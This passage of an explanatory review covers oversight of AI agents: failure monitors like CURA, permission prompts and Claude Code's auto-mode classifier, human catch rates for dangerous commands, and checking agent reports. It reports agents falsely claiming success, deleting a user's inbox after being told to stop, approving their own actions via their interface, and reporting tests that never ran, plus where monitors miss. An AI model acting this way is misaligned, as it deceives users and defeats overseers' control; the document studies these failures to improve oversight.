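All of this assumes that the agent knows when it is in trouble, which can be an unsafe assumption. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) tested an agent built with Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus on 361 desktop tasks from OSWorld, an earlier version of the benchmark mentioned above. The agent failed 71 tasks and claimed success in 64 of them. It had a command for reporting failure but never used it in about 9,100 calls to the model. In one failed run, the agent wrote "Wait, I've been going in circles" in its reasoning and later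 reported that the task was done.

CURA is a monitor that watches the agent from outside and doesn't rely on its final report. At each step it checks six signals:

- how often the agent has recently written phrases such as "not working" or "different approach"
- how far the step's length, duration and effect on the screen differ from those in successful runs
- how unexpected the next screen is
- how much text the agent produces
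- how varied the screens it visits are
- how new the current screen is

CURA combines these into a step score, S, and keeps a running total, W:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Sₜ − 0.5).

A step that scores 1.5 adds 1 to the total, and a step that scores 0 subtracts 0.5, though the total never falls below zero. At one setting, the alarm goes off when the total reaches 16.97. Seventeen steps in a row with a score of 1.5 would set it off, but a few slightly odd steps wouldn't.

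Kumar and colleagues set this limit using successful runs. The method guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the share of successful runs that trigger a false alarm stays below a chosen level. It doesn't guarantee that CURA will catch any failures. In their tests, it did as follows:

| False alarms allowed | False alarms in successful runs | Failures caught | Median warning before the end |
|---|---|---|---|
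| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 steps |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 steps |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 steps |

The share of failures caught was three to five percentage points lower when the researchers held back runs for testing. The guarantee also holds only while the agent's successful runs resemble those used to set the limit. When Kumar and colleagues gave the agent a stronger planner, the false-alarm rate tripled.

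At the 10% setting, about 30 failures and 19 successes set off the alarm, so roughly six in ten alarms were real. That share would be smaller with a more reliable agent. If only 5% of runs failed and CURA's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about one in four alarms would be real. The absence of an alarm isn't very reassuring either, because 13% of the runs without one failed, well above the 2.1% at which the example rule recommends a question.

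It's less clear what the agent should ask once the alarm goes off. CURA detects signs of trouble but doesn't identify the cause, and it could barely distinguish the failures a new plan would fix from the rest. In the experiment, the alarm triggered a call to a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, instead of a person. When the researchers reran 70 of the failures, the alarm went off in 38 and the agent completed 23. They also reran 46 successful runs that had set off false alarms, and eight of these failed the second time. Overall, completed tasks rose from 290 to 305.

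CURA is best at catching failures in which the agent struggles for a long time and repeats itself. It caught 61% of failures in tasks that used several applications, 22% in browser tasks and none in document or media-player tasks, where failed runs tended to end quickly and without visible struggle. In one document task, the agent carried out its plan correctly, but the plan assumed the wrong formatting. An agent that looks up Tuesday's prices for a Saturday visit would also show no sign of trouble.

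To catch that error, a monitor has to compare the agent's choices with what the user wants. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* tests this on real coding sessions, cut off just before the user objected. The best of eight models scored 0.52 out of 1 for identifying the decision the user then questioned.

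## Does approving each action keep people in control?

Action approval makes an agent pause for permission even when it hasn't detected a problem and so wouldn't ask for help. The software around the model has to enforce the pause, because telling the agent to wait may not be enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop.

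An enforced pause gives the person a veto. The veto is useful only if they're still paying attention when a bad action comes up and can recognise it from what the prompt shows them.

### Choosing which actions need approval

Magentic-UI has an action guard that decides when to pause. Mozannar and colleagues have developers label each type of action in advance:

| Label | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
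| Always irreversible | Uploading a file | The user has to approve it |
| Maybe irreversible | Clicking a button | A language model judges whether the user has to approve it |
| Never irreversible | Scrolling down a page | The agent goes ahead |

A judge has to assess clicks because their effects can differ greatly. On the aquarium's website, one click chooses Saturday and another pays for the passes.

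The twelve people who tried Magentic-UI disagreed about which actions should need their approval. Six thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, while four wanted prompts for payments. Two preferred more prompts than necessary, so that nothing important could go ahead without their approval. Four wanted a third option besides approving and refusing. For example, a parent might want to say "yes, but buy the pass that admits a guest".

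Mozannar and colleagues also ran 24 tests in which requests or web pages tried to get the agent to do something harmful. None succeeded with the default settings. The action guard wasn't the only protection, though. The agents also worked in isolated containers with a browser that held none of the user's passwords, so even a harmful action that the user approved couldn't have reached anything sensitive. When the researchers switched off the protections, some attacks worked, and in one case the agent logged in to its own interface and approved actions that a person was supposed to review.

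### Permission prompts in Claude Code

In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent can read files freely but must ask before most edits, network connections and shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything on the computer. The prompt shows the command with a short description, such as "Run the test suite". According to Anthropic's documentation, the user can allow the command, allow it and stop prompts for similar ones, or refuse it. They can add a comment to any of these choices, and if they refuse, the agent receives the comment as the reason and keeps working. This is close to the third option that people wanted in Magentic-UI.

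When a user chooses "don't ask again" for a shell command, Claude Code saves an allow rule. Users can also write their own rules to allow, ask about or deny certain commands. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, so a broad ban overrides a narrow permission. But the rules match the text of a command, and users or agents can often write the same command in more than one way. Anthropic therefore warns users not to treat a deny rule as a security boundary.

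Frequent permission prompts prevent users from starting a large task and walking away, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out. Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands by hand. Five percent allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed whole programming languages, which in practice permits nearly as much. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

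### Letting a classifier decide

In August 2026, Anthropic began to make auto mode the default in Claude Code. By 12 November, interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* sets out how it checks an action:

1. The user's own rules apply first, except for allow-rules broad enough to let almost any command through.
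2. Claude Code allows most read-only actions and edits to files in the project folder.
3. A classifier, which is a second language model, allows or blocks everything else.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the task.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model considers the same information again, this time with written reasoning. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for an early version. The company measured them on 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions, and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted:

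| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The reasoning stage removes nearly all the needless blocks but lets more bad actions through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) hasn't given it permission to overwrite the project's history.

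The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages the agent reads. This prevents the agent from using its explanations to win approval, and makes it harder for a malicious web page to influence the decision. But if an agent wants to cancel a job by its number, the classifier may not be able to determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

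Auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session, and resumes if the user approves the action. An allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks but not the session total. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, an agent would have to attempt about 5,000 harmless actions to collect twenty mistaken blocks (20/0.004). If mistakes were independent, three in a row would happen about once in 16 million (0.004³). So when the manual prompt appears, the agent has probably kept trying something it shouldn't do, or the classifier lacks some fact that would explain the blocked actions. This fallback responds only to blocks, so it doesn't stop dangerous actions that the classifier lets through.

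Users can also set limits in conversation. If the parent says "don't buy anything until I've seen the total", the classifier should block purchases until the parent lifts the limit. Claude Code can lose such a limit when it condenses a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for limits that must hold. For users who still want to approve some actions themselves, such as publishing code, Anthropic's configuration guide suggests ask rules, which make Claude Code ask the user before taking those actions while the classifier handles the rest.

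### Do people catch a dangerous command?

To compare auto mode with human approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They did coding work in an environment built for the study, and knew that they were under evaluation but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous could run, because only the text had changed. The testers blocked 143 of these commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89.0%. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of them blocked, which is enough to fill in the rest:

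| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester allowed** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either a tester or the classifier could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 (89.6%), only slightly more than the 89.0% the classifier would have stopped alone.

People would contribute more if they caught more of what the classifier missed, but the testers blocked only 6 of its 116 misses (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 commands it blocked (15%). If their mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the misses. Six is a small number, but the gap suggests that commands the classifier misses also tend to look harmless to people. A reviewer who caught half of the misses would raise the combined rate to 94.5%, so a person could still help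 by reviewing much better than these testers did.

The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, whereas the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from answering many requests. But if Anthropic's vendor didn't randomize the timing of the test, some of the drop could be because people who click through 50 prompts are faster and less careful from the beginning.

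Fatigue explains only part of the problem, because testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session. Sending people fewer prompts might keep them catching about 17% of dangerous commands, but the classifier would still catch far more.

Outside the experiment, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. Anthropic concludes that many people approve commands by reflex. The approval rate alone can't show this, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve them too. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Users may also reject plans more often because a plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command. The experiment is better evidence of inattention because the right answer was always to refuse.

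Its biggest weakness is that the testers weren't working on their own projects, so a wrong answer couldn't delete anything they cared about. They may also have assumed that a test environment was safe to damage. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer prompts. The classifier's 89% on these commands is still impressive, but the testers' 13.6% may be well below what developers would catch on a system they would have to repair themselves.

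### What developers say about permission requests

A study of software practitioners gives some support to that objection. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Several interviewees said they paid less attention when the agent worked in a controlled environment, and 82% of the 107 were more willing to grant permission in one. About three in ten were more careful at work than on personal projects. Testers in a purpose-built environment might relax for the same reason.

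Of the respondents, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. Some 77% looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% at requests they didn't expect. A third said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports from volunteers, and people may overestimate how closely they read.

Prompts are also tiring for people who do read them. One interviewee called manual approval exhausting, and another said that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the purpose, which was to work faster. Deadlines made this worse, and some people approved requests without much thought. Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a preference. If it learns from a tired user's clicks, it may automate decisions that the user never really made.

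Refusing an action doesn't always keep people in control either. One interviewee turned down several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the limits they had set. An agent should look for another way if the user objected only to the method, but not if they objected to the goal. For example, if a parent refuses to let an agent buy passes, the agent might look for a cheaper seller even though the parent no longer wants passes. Salerno and colleagues recommend that interfaces let users say whether they object to the method or the goal.

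### Approvals in everyday tasks

Yan tested approvals with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, described in plain language. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond them, such as adding travel insurance for 12 dollars, reading bank transactions or permanently deleting an old timesheet. Participants had one of three kinds of control:

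| Kind of control | Average number of prompts | Actions beyond the task blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model approves some actions and passes on the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Participants set rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People who approved every action blocked more than four times the share that Anthropic's testers did. They saw only 18 prompts, and "add travel insurance" is easier to understand than a shell command. The tests also measured different things. A participant who approved the insurance may have wanted it, in which case they were using their control rather than failing to pay attention. Most people (88%) let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to.

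The model in the second group asked participants about all seven actions that went beyond the task, and they approved nearly half of them. Flagging the right actions didn't ensure that people refused them, and cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 didn't make people stricter.

Setting rules in advance did worst. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions were left until the day. In this group, 148 actions beyond the task went ahead, and participants had personally approved 133 of them. Yan assigned some later recruits only to this group, so the comparison isn't fully randomised. Participants reported having a lot of control with all three designs, though the amount they blocked differed a good deal.

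### Harm and attacks outside the experiment

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 on a scale from 0 to 10. The sessions had been flagged by Anthropic's safety system and came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A score of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Harm scoring 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level.

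These percentages are hard to interpret because they cover only flagged sessions. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 sessions cause serious unintended harm in both modes, and the safety system flags all of them. If it also flags 149 harmless manual sessions and 407 harmless auto sessions, the harmful share of flagged sessions is 6.3% (10/159) in manual mode and 2.4% (10/417) in auto mode, though auto mode is no safer. Users also chose their own modes, and people who approve actions by hand may work on riskier systems. Self-selection also affects Anthropic's finding that Team and Enterprise users who adopt auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. These users may have been more productive anyway, and the number of pull requests doesn't measure the quality of their work.

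Anthropic commissioned outside testers to hide malicious instructions in material that the agent reads. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded when its latest models ran without auto mode or other safeguards, so most of the protection in this test came from the models. In another test, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, planted harmful actions in coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

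Willison (2026), a developer who writes about AI tools, agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them safe. But Willison wants more independent evidence about attacks, and notes that a classifier that catches 89% of dangerous commands still allows the other 11%.

### Limits the user never stated

Clearly dangerous commands may be the easiest for a classifier to judge. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the automatic checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on a harder kind. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files from a range of experiments but didn't say whose. The agent should have deleted only the user's own. It tried to delete a colleague's files too, and the checker approved the deletion.

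Across 128 tasks like this, Claude Code's checker approved 54% of the actions that went beyond the intended limits, Qwen Code's approved 80% and Codex's approved 93%. The checkers also blocked between 10% and 37% of permitted actions. None of them distinguished permitted actions from forbidden ones to a statistically significant degree. The result for Claude Code is based on only 24 forbidden actions, and when Yang and colleagues resubmitted them, the number it approved varied between 10 and 16.

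The checkers couldn't have done much better, because 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Codex's checker did no better with a more capable model, approving 82 of its 84 forbidden actions, compared with 77 with the default model.

Adding one sentence to the request that stated the limits made a large difference:

| Checker | Forbidden actions approved, before → after | Permitted actions blocked, before → after |
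|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

These figures come from a repeat check of the recorded actions that included the 132 that depended on missing rules, so the starting rates differ slightly from the original ones. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they attempted no forbidden actions. Telling the agent what it may touch therefore worked better than checking each action afterwards. But Yang and colleagues took the sentences stating the limits from the answer key, and a real user would have to think of every limit without that help.

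Some mistakes remained even when the checker had the rule. In one run, Codex's checker rated 30 medium-risk actions as poorly authorised but still approved 16 of them, mostly because the damage would be small or reversible. That damage may still matter to the colleague whose files disappear.

### Which actions should go to a person?

The best argument for keeping a human in the process is that users may know of limits they haven't stated. A user may know that the files belong to a colleague but have forgotten to mention it, and the classifier has no access to that information. But the user can act on it only if the approval prompt shows who owns the files.

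For routine actions, the case for automated screening is stronger than the case for having a person approve each one. Screening isn't subject to fatigue and rarely interrupts the user. Many users already skip approval prompts, and for them the alternative is often no check at all. Anthropic says its own auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

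The rule for interrupting (p × a × L > c) shows how much the value of a permission prompt depends on the person's attention. Suppose reading a prompt takes ten seconds (c) and a dangerous action would destroy ten hours of work (L). If the person has a 17% chance of catching the danger (a), a prompt is worth showing when more than about one action in 600 is dangerous (p). After 50 prompts, when the person catches only 5%, more than one action in 180 must be dangerous. Routine prompts can therefore make the important ones less useful.

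Suppose one in 100 commands of some type is dangerous, and a classifier removes 89% of those. About one in 900 of the remaining commands is dangerous, which is too few to justify a prompt even for a fresh reviewer. If the loss were a hundred times larger, the break-even point would be about one in 60,000, and the prompt would be worth showing. A human check after the classifier therefore makes sense for deleting a company's database but not for running a test.

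The few prompts that remain could also be more informative. Salerno and colleagues suggest showing whether the user can undo an action and how. For the aquarium passes, the prompt could show the price, the no-refund policy and a note that the youth price in the comparison is an estimate. The parent would then have a reason to check the calculation before paying.

Some protections don't depend on anyone reading a prompt. The test software in *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a study of approval for coding agents, rolls back a command if the approver blocks it. Rolling back can undo changes to files but not a payment that has left the bank. Willison prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. A parent could do this by giving the agent a prepaid card with just enough money for the passes, which would limit the loss even if the parent approved the wrong purchase.

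## Can people tell whether the agent did the job right?

An approval prompt might let the aquarium family stop a payment, but they couldn't tell from it whether the saving was right. Once the agent has finished, someone has to check its answer, or the steps behind it, against the evidence. People miss many errors when they do this, and often remain confident in the result.

### What people noticed in the aquarium answers

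The 12 people who ran the aquarium question for Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues appear to be the same 12 who tried Magentic-UI for Mozannar and colleagues. The tasks and the number of participants match, and the first paper mentions that its sessions served several projects. The two papers therefore provide evidence from one experiment rather than two.

| Task | Wrong results | What typically went wrong |
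|---|---|---|
| Put a pizza in the cart | 1 of 9 | The log listed three added items, but the cart held two |
| Save all the tuna appetizers from a recipe site | 5 of 10 | The agent never scrolled down to the appetizer section |
| Work out the saving on aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | The agent estimated the youth price |

The agent estimated the youth price in six of the aquarium runs. Three participants noticed, but none of the three reached the right answer. Two participants realised that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. The researchers also scored generously, accepting any default the agent chose unless the participant had specified something else.

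Some people noticed a problem but accepted the result anyway. One saw that the agent wasn't on the aquarium's official website, which "kinda defeats the point", but decided to trust it. Another saw that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and thought that was probably good enough. The second person knew what was missing, but the first didn't know how far off the aquarium price might be.

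### Three ways to summarise a trace

Participants found Magentic-UI's trace long and repetitive, especially if they returned to it after doing something else. The researchers therefore made three kinds of summary by hand:

- A flowchart showed the agent's actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- A "citation" summary explained the answer in a paragraph, with underlined phrases that opened the matching screenshots.
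- A "specification" listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, then judged finished answers to web research questions. They could call an answer right or wrong, or say they lacked the information to confirm it. For some tasks, the researchers accepted this third response as correct.

| Summary | Correct judgments of wrong answers | Correct judgments of right answers | Average time |
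|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

Each summary came with its own set of tasks, so the specification may have done best partly because its tasks were easier to judge. The participants' explanations are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart of the aquarium task would look reasonable even if the agent had guessed one of the prices, because finding the prices and passes and then doing the sum is the right procedure.

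Because the specification left out the process, some participants felt lost without the order of the steps. They went back to the full trace more often with the specification than with the other summaries.

### Faster checking, but no more errors found

For a third study, the researchers combined the specification with the trace. The interface marked each requirement with a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent lacked the information, or a red cross if the agent had contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

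The researchers report the differences as Hedges' g, which measures a difference between two averages relative to how much individual results vary:

g = J × (M_new − M_old) / s

M_new and M_old are the averages with the new and old interfaces, s is the standard deviation, and J is a correction for small samples, slightly below 1. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 271 seconds on average with the old interface and 230 with the new one. Before rounding, the difference is −41.2 seconds and the standard deviation is about 61.7 seconds. Their ratio is −0.67, or −0.65 after the correction. The minus sign means that participants took less time with the new interface. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the times follow a bell curve, an effect of −0.65 means that the average time with the new interface is shorter than about 74% of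 the times with the old one.

| Measure | Old | New | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Share of all judgments that were correct | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The intervals are wide because the study was small. The interval for time includes zero, so the new interface may not save time, and the interval for confidence only just excludes zero.

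The rise in accuracy from 73% to 77% is a difference of two judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The gain came from the right answers, of which they rejected two with the old interface and none with the new one.

Confidence also became a worse indicator of whether an accepted answer was right. With the old interface, people who accepted a right answer reported an average confidence of 5.0, compared with 3.6 for those who accepted a wrong one, so doubt was a reason to look again. With the new interface, the averages were 4.7 for right answers and 4.8 for wrong ones.

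The green ticks may explain this. The researchers marked up the traces by hand and ticked a requirement whenever the agent had recorded it as met, even if it wasn't. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easiest to check, such as the arithmetic. In the aquarium task, checking the arithmetic would confirm the step the agent was least likely to get wrong.

Two features of the test may have hidden some of the benefit. Participants could use a browser, and many redid the task themselves, which would have helped them equally with both interfaces. Each question also had one correct answer, so participants had little to gain from the list of assumptions. Three participants disagreed with assumptions on the list and would have changed them in their own work. For example, a parent who read "assumes the family lives outside Washington State" could correct that assumption without finding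 any error in the trace.

Catching 13 of 24 errors is still useful. Suppose an agent gets 20 of 100 tasks wrong, and the user catches errors at that rate and never rejects a right answer. The user finds about 11 of the 20 errors and accepts the other 89 answers, nine of which are wrong. This reduces the error rate among accepted answers from 20% to about 10%. But the user has to examine all 100 answers, and still can't tell which nine are wrong.

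### Errors that pass the tests

Programmers can run tests as well as read a trace, but a test catches only the errors it covers. A silent defect is an error in finished work that no visible check or warning reveals. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how 36 people with at least basic Python skills dealt with such defects.

Each participant did six short programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one that visibly failed the supplied checks and one that passed them but had a hidden defect. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the supplied checks covered only basic functions.

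Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). Most of the others had checked the program in some way:

| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a particular requirement, but not the broken one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
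| Fixed it after a relevant test | 26 |
| Fixed it in another way | 2 |

In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a member's charges and subtract any refunds, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal the error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Participants who only asked the agent to "check" its code relied on the agent to think of that test.

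The aquarium answer needs the same kind of targeted check. A user can catch a guessed youth price by opening the ticket page and looking for the real one, but not by redoing the sum.

Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5 after each task. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they gave a 4 or a 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect than when they hadn't (4.30 versus 4.12 in the first round, 4.22 versus 3.94 in the second). Between the rounds they saw how their first three programs had done, but this didn't noticeably improve how well their confidence matched their results.

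Ratings of thoroughness were more useful than ratings of confidence. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost a point higher on the task where they fixed the defect. They also spent longer on that task, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8, though fixing a defect itself takes time. "Did I check this as carefully as I usually do?" may be a better question than "Am I sure?" But participants gave the rating after the task, and people who have just found a defect may remember their checking as more thorough.

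Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. People who often delegate to agents may get better at giving instructions without learning to recognise a wrong program.

### How long a visible failure keeps people alert

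Some participants said they checked more carefully after seeing the agent fail. When a silent defect came directly after a visible failure, they fixed it in 12 of 24 tasks. When one correct task came between the two, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. This suggests that a single success may be enough to make people check less carefully.

The evidence is thin because the second group had six people. The counts also give 13 fixes after a visible failure, while the paper's overall rate implies 14. Across the whole experiment, people did about equally well on silent defects before and after a visible failure (39% and 40%).

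In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people improved more clearly between the two rounds, fixing 10 of 36 silent defects in the first and 18 of 35 in the second. They were no more likely to check in the second round, but they more often tested something relevant and understood what they saw. Learning that a program they had trusted was wrong may have taught them what to look for, although practice could also explain the improvement. In ordinary work, nobody tells users afterwards which of the results they accepted contained a silent defect.

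### What an agent's report leaves out

Many users start with the agent's final message and read the trace only if something looks odd. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such messages with what agents had done in 5,851 real coding sessions. The software around the agent logs each command and file edit, so the log doesn't depend on the agent's account.

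A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. A model that saw only the report and tried to list the kinds of action the agent had taken scored an average F1 of 0.20 against the log.

A report has to leave out most of the log, or it would be just as long. The numbers don't show whether the missing actions mattered, since opening a file counts as much as deleting a database. Reports were only 1.6 percentage points less complete in sessions where the developer later changed the agent's code, so an unusually thin report is not much of a warning sign.

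Some agents reported things that hadn't happened. One wrote "All tests pass", but its log showed only text searches through the test files. Another said it had created a pull request, but it hadn't run any command to do so. The researchers tried to measure how common such claims are using a model, but its judgments agreed poorly with a human reader's, so they drew no conclusion about the rate.

They also tested whether reports describe the plan rather than the work. For this they used a repair index:

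repair = LCS(R, P)/|R| − LCS(R, L)/|R|

R, P and L are the sequences of actions in the report, plan and log, and |R| is the number of actions in the report. LCS is the largest number of actions that two sequences share in the same order. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the file but doesn't run the tests, then reports doing all three. The report shares three actions with the plan and two with the log, so the index is 3/3 − 2/3, or about 0.33.

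The median index across 2,327 sessions was exactly zero, so reports didn't generally favour the plan. But the index rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55. Part of this correlation follows from how the index is defined. If the log contains every planned step in order, anything the report shares with the plan it also shares with the log, so the index can't be above zero. This makes the correlation weaker evidence that agents rewrite events to fit their plans, though the report of tests that never ran shows what such rewriting would look like.

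Users also need to know what the agent couldn't do. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' comparison of summaries, one participant ranked the specification first because it showed what the agent had been unable to find, while the other two summaries conveyed unjustified confidence. For the aquarium family, the youth price is missing. If the report mentions this, the parent knows exactly what to look up and doesn't have to find the gap in the log.

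### Can a second model find the decisions that matter?

A log can be too long to read, so a user might have another model look for the decisions worth checking. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* tests how well models do this with AgentMonBench, a benchmark in three parts of 100 examples each:

- In SpecGAP, the researchers delete some of the requirements from a program's description. The monitor has to find behaviour in the program that the description no longer covers.
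- In SilentSwap, they change five behaviours in a program without causing its existing tests to fail. The monitor has to find and explain the changes.
- FeedbackTrace uses the real coding sessions described earlier, in which the monitor has to identify the decision that the user then questioned.

The researchers also tried organising the evidence first. Ordinary software, with no language model, groups each request with the actions and responses that followed it, or each condition in a program with the operation and result it leads to. Every item keeps a link to its source. The table shows averages across all eight models, on scales from 0 to 1:

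| Part | What the monitor had to do | Original material | Organised evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Identify the missing requirement | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| SpecGAP | Find the evidence | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| SilentSwap | Explain the change | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| SilentSwap | Find the changed code | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| FeedbackTrace | Identify the decision | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| FeedbackTrace | Find the evidence | 0.51 | 0.56 |

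Organising the evidence helped models find the right place more than it helped them understand what they found there, most clearly in SilentSwap. Programmers also misread evidence of the defect that they had produced themselves, in five of the silent-defect tasks. Three of the models had more trouble with long sessions. With the original material, they found relevant evidence in about 67% of the shortest FeedbackTrace sessions but only 42% of the longest.

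FeedbackTrace is the most realistic part, but it includes only decisions that a user eventually questioned. It leaves out decisions that nobody noticed, where a monitor may be most useful. SpecGAP and SilentSwap cover hidden decisions, but the researchers created those decisions themselves.

These tests involved no users, so they don't show whether people would act on a monitor's findings. The researchers also added the method to Codex and tried it on five research tasks with known problems. In one, a check of an online service passed because it reused saved responses instead of contacting the service. Codex disclosed this only when it had the extra review. These five selected cases illustrate the method, but they are not enough to estimate how often it would help or how many false alarms it would raise.

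### Showing the workflow afterwards

Redrawing a long trace as a diagram can also make it readable. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built Trace2Flow, a tool that turns a finished run into a graph of connected steps. Users can open a step to see its inputs and outputs, or run it again with different settings.

Twenty regular users of AI agents took part in 46 review sessions. In half of them they had a chat window with the prompt, a list of completed steps and the final output, and in the other half they also had the graph. They judged correctly whether the agent had completed the task in 7 of 23 sessions with chat alone and 15 of 23 with the graph. The benefit depended on the error:

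| Error | Correct with chat | Correct with the graph |
|---|---|---|
| The agent accepted a fictional place in a CV as a location in Europe | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| The prompt sent two groups of articles to the wrong places | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The prompt left out a separate sheet for non-fiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent saved old customer reviews along with the new ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

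The graph helped most when the error changed the graph's shape. One participant saw branches leading to two sheets and realised there should be a third. The fictional place didn't change the shape, because a step that checks a location looks the same whether or not the place exists.

In the second and third rows, the agent followed its instructions and the mistake was in the prompt. A graph can therefore show users the consequences of what they asked for, which is useful even when the agent makes no mistakes.

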